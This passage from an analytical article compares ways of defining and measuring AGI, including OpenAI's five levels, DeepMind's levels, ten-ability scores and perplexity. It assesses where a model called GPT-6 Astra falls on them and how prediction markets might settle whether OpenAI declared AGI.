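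Altman's remarks gave traders little guidance. Before Astra's release, he told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. On the Sources podcast, also before the release, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". He said it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance, Information Age reported.

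On September 3, 2026, Brockman briefed reporters on Astra. He left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, but added "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Fried reported this as Brockman's personal belief. Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect because the Microsoft clause was gone, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He did not place Astra on the five-level scale in any of these accounts.

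The April and June prices can't show how traders interpreted the briefing. Under Polymarket's rules, there is a case for both "yes" and "no". Brockman is surely an official representative, and some headlines reported that OpenAI or its president had declared the AGI era. But he gave a personal opinion, invited others to disagree and avoided calling it a formal declaration. The case for "no" seems stronger, especially under Kalshi's rule, which mentions only an announcement by OpenAI.

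ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that compares the rules of prediction markets, noted in June that Polymarket's rule names more than one source and has no way to settle a disagreement between them. Disputes go to UMA's Optimistic Oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it. Holders of a digital token vote on the challenges, and they would have to decide whether a statement like "I think we're there" is an announcement based on its wording.

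## How the scale compares with other definitions of AGI

Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still expect AGI decades apart because they define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people who share a definition and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

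OpenAI's scale and other definitions of AGI differ in what they measure, which people they compare AI with, who judges the result, and whether that result is a threshold or a score. OpenAI's levels are thresholds for kinds of activity, such as conversing, acting and inventing. Only Level 2 compares AI with people, and OpenAI has not appointed anyone to judge whether a level has been reached.

### Google DeepMind's levels

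*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presented a scale from Google DeepMind researchers eight months before OpenAI's became public. That scale compares a system with adults who have the skill in question, so an AI that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

An "Emerging" system (Level 1) is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" one (Level 2) does at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" (Level 3) means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" (Level 4) means the 99th, and "Superhuman" (Level 5) means better than everyone.

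Morris and colleagues divide each level of their scale into a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold is at narrow Level 5 because it does a single task better than the world's top scientists. To qualify for a general level, a system must reach that level's percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, they put ChatGPT at general Level 1. They thought the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter best fitted Level 4, which is comparable to a professional in the top 1%, and that many other definitions probably best fitted Level 2, which is comparable to an average professional.

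A separate table ranks autonomy, from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users choose how much to allow, so they could use a highly capable system only as a tool.

Level 3 therefore means different things on the two companies' scales. A system that only answered questions, but did so better than 90% of professionals in most fields, would be at DeepMind's Level 3 without being an agent in OpenAI's sense. An assistant that spent four days filling in forms for someone, with a new trainee's skill, would reach OpenAI's Level 3 but only DeepMind's Level 1. On DeepMind's autonomy table, Level 3 is "collaborator" and Level 5 is "agent". A forecast of "Level 3 by 2027" could refer to Level 3 on any of these scales.

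DeepMind's levels have a clearer human standard than OpenAI's, but forecasters can't score them either. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and didn't specify which tasks count. They said only that the share of tasks a system must master would be very high but probably below 100%.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticized dividing AI systems into narrow and general because generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to measure agents, repeats the criticism. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality from G.1 (mastery of a single task) to G.5 (every human cognitive task). AlphaGo gets G.1 because it plays only the board game Go, and a Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 because it handles a group of related tasks.

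This is an improvement, but the grades are coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3 because they work across several domains. The next grade requires working across a majority of human cognitive domains, which nobody can verify without a list of those domains.

### DeepMind's proposed tests

In March 2026, a DeepMind team that included Morris published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

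Evaluators first give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that it can't have seen in training, and an independent party audits the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. OpenAI's Level 2 comparison, by contrast, denies tools only to the person. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the adults the AI beats on each faculty.

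The result is a profile of ten percentiles, which shows poor memory even when reasoning is excellent. Scoring above the sample's median on all ten is a lower bar than DeepMind's Level 2 for specialized skills, because most adults with a secondary education can't program or read an X-ray, while Level 2 compares the AI only with people who can.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method with three hypothetical systems and gave no results for real ones. They also found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academics to fill them.

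### Adding up ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores real systems against that definition. The score covers ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and an AI that scores 100% is AGI.

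| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

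The definition consists of task descriptions with examples, so anyone can do the grading, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected different graders to reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes how much this leaves to discretion, including how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight the abilities. Equal weights are hard to defend in detail. For example, speed counts as much as reasoning, whereas Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware.

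The main objection to adding up scores for separate abilities is that high scores in some can offset a total failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter way to combine the scores, using the generalized mean:

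M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here the *s* values are the scores on *n* abilities, and *p* sets how far a strength can offset a weakness. At *p* = 1 the result is the simple average. As *p* falls toward 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down the most of the three. A system with scores of 90 and 10 on two abilities gets 50, 30 and 18 respectively. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with 58% on the simple average as Fourati calculates it, and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

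Fourati is right that a complete failure should count heavily, but the exact figure of 24% deserves little weight. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but using a number a hundred times larger, though still tiny, would raise it to about 25%.

### The Microsoft contract

AGI also had a meaning in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. At first, OpenAI's board alone decided whether the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

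Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information described and Willison quotes. This threshold is more precise than "most economically valuable work", but accountants couldn't verify it because it concerns profits the systems could make, not profits already made. Profit is also the wrong measure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent, and strong competition could keep a general AI from earning much.

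In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI said at the time that it had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

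The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause no longer applied. The panel was a better judge than OpenAI's board because it was independent, but forecasters could have relied on it only if they had known what the panel would count as AGI.

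### Perplexity

Perplexity is not a definition of AGI, but it makes a useful contrast with the measures above because nobody has to judge the result. It is a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, and *n* is the number of words. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

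The five levels describe what AI can do but are hard to measure precisely, and perplexity has the opposite problem for forecasting. Forecasters could settle a question about perplexity to several decimal places if everyone used the same text, but they would not learn from the answer whether AI could book a flight or run a company.

| Measure | What it measures | Human comparison | Judge | Result |
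|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | Kinds of activity | People with doctorates, at Level 2 only | None appointed | Five thresholds |
| DeepMind's levels | Performance and generality | Adults who have the skill | None appointed | Thresholds, each narrow or general |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Ten faculties | Adults with a secondary education | Evaluators, with an independent audit | Ten percentiles |
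| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities | A well-educated adult | Anyone | Score, with AGI at 100% |
| Microsoft contract | Potential profits | None | OpenAI's board, then also a panel | Threshold of about $100 billion |
| Perplexity | Prediction of text | None built in | Anyone with access to the model's probabilities | Score |

### Where GPT-6 Astra falls

Brockman thought OpenAI had reached AGI with GPT-6 Astra, a judgment that depends heavily on the measure used. The best outside evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions. According to R&D World, every leading system scored below 1% when the test launched.

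ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median is a fairly demanding standard because it covers only people who finished the level. ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is far more open-ended. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the test in the first setup.

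On OpenAI's five levels, Astra is clearly a reasoner on the weak reading. It takes actions, as Level 3 requires, but the published evidence falls well short of showing that it can work for several days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

Astra also meets the weak reading of Level 4. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI says Astra "helped" to lower it to 186, which leaves open how much Astra did by itself. The launch post contains no evidence that Astra can do the work of an organization.

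Nobody has published a total for Astra on the ten abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still used the 2025 scores. Astra's mathematical ability could not raise its total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. Full marks for reasoning and for avoiding made-up facts would raise the total by seven points to 64%. Long-term memory is harder to judge. Astra can keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as workarounds that hide a missing ability.

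Astra can't be placed firmly on DeepMind's levels either. It surely beats the median skilled adult at mathematics, but Level 2 of the general column requires this on most cognitive tasks. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades, Astra is at least G.3, because ChatGPT-3.5 was. No one has published a profile of Astra on the cognitive framework. The Microsoft clause ended four months before Astra's release. OpenAI's launch post reports neither a perplexity nor a time horizon.

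### Researchers who rejected the AGI label

Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Matching all human capabilities is a much stricter standard than the charter definition, under which a system could fail a child's puzzle and still qualify by outperforming adults at most paid work. Walsh could therefore be right even if Brockman is also right about the charter definition.

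Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also rejected the label, but on different grounds. She argued that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. The charter definition depends on what counts as economically valuable, which varies with wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The looser definition on OpenAI's website, "generally smarter than humans", led her to ask which humans, and smarter at what. Her argument against declaring AGI is strong, but it applies equally to the claim that Astra has definitely fallen short.

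Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He gave no definition of AGI in the remark that Information Age quoted.

### What the five levels capture and omit

Invention is one of the things that OpenAI's scale covers and the other measures mostly miss. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be strong evidence for Level 4 but would add nothing to a score on the ten abilities, because that score stops at the level of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure creativity objectively, so they test only abilities that contribute to it.

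OpenAI's scale also covers action over a long period. DeepMind's autonomy table comes close to this, but it describes how people choose to use a system. OpenAI's scale has a level for collective work too, whereas the other measures rate one system at a time. Burnell and colleagues would count any AI helpers as part of the system, so they would test a company staffed by a thousand agents as a single system.

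The scale's most serious omission for forecasting AGI is breadth. It doesn't specify how many fields a system must work in at any level, so an AI could be an agent only in programming and an innovator only in mathematics. It also omits reliability, whereas a time horizon always comes with a success rate. Presgraves (2026) adds in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* that even a Level 5 system might act only when prompted. The scale does allow this, though a company might well prefer an AI that waits for instructions.

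OpenAI's levels also don't mention physical tasks, so it is unclear whether "the work of an organization" at Level 5 includes physical work, such as laying bricks for a building firm. DeepMind's levels explicitly don't require physical tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out abilities such as touch and movement.

Finally, OpenAI's scale does not cover risk. Morris and colleagues link their levels to particular dangers, such as mass job losses at the Expert level. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer a pandemic or attack power grids as separate types, which could arrive before AGI. Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Testers found that without safeguards it could break into well-protected web browsers through previously unknown flaws. Readers could not learn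 this from Astra's level on the five-level scale.
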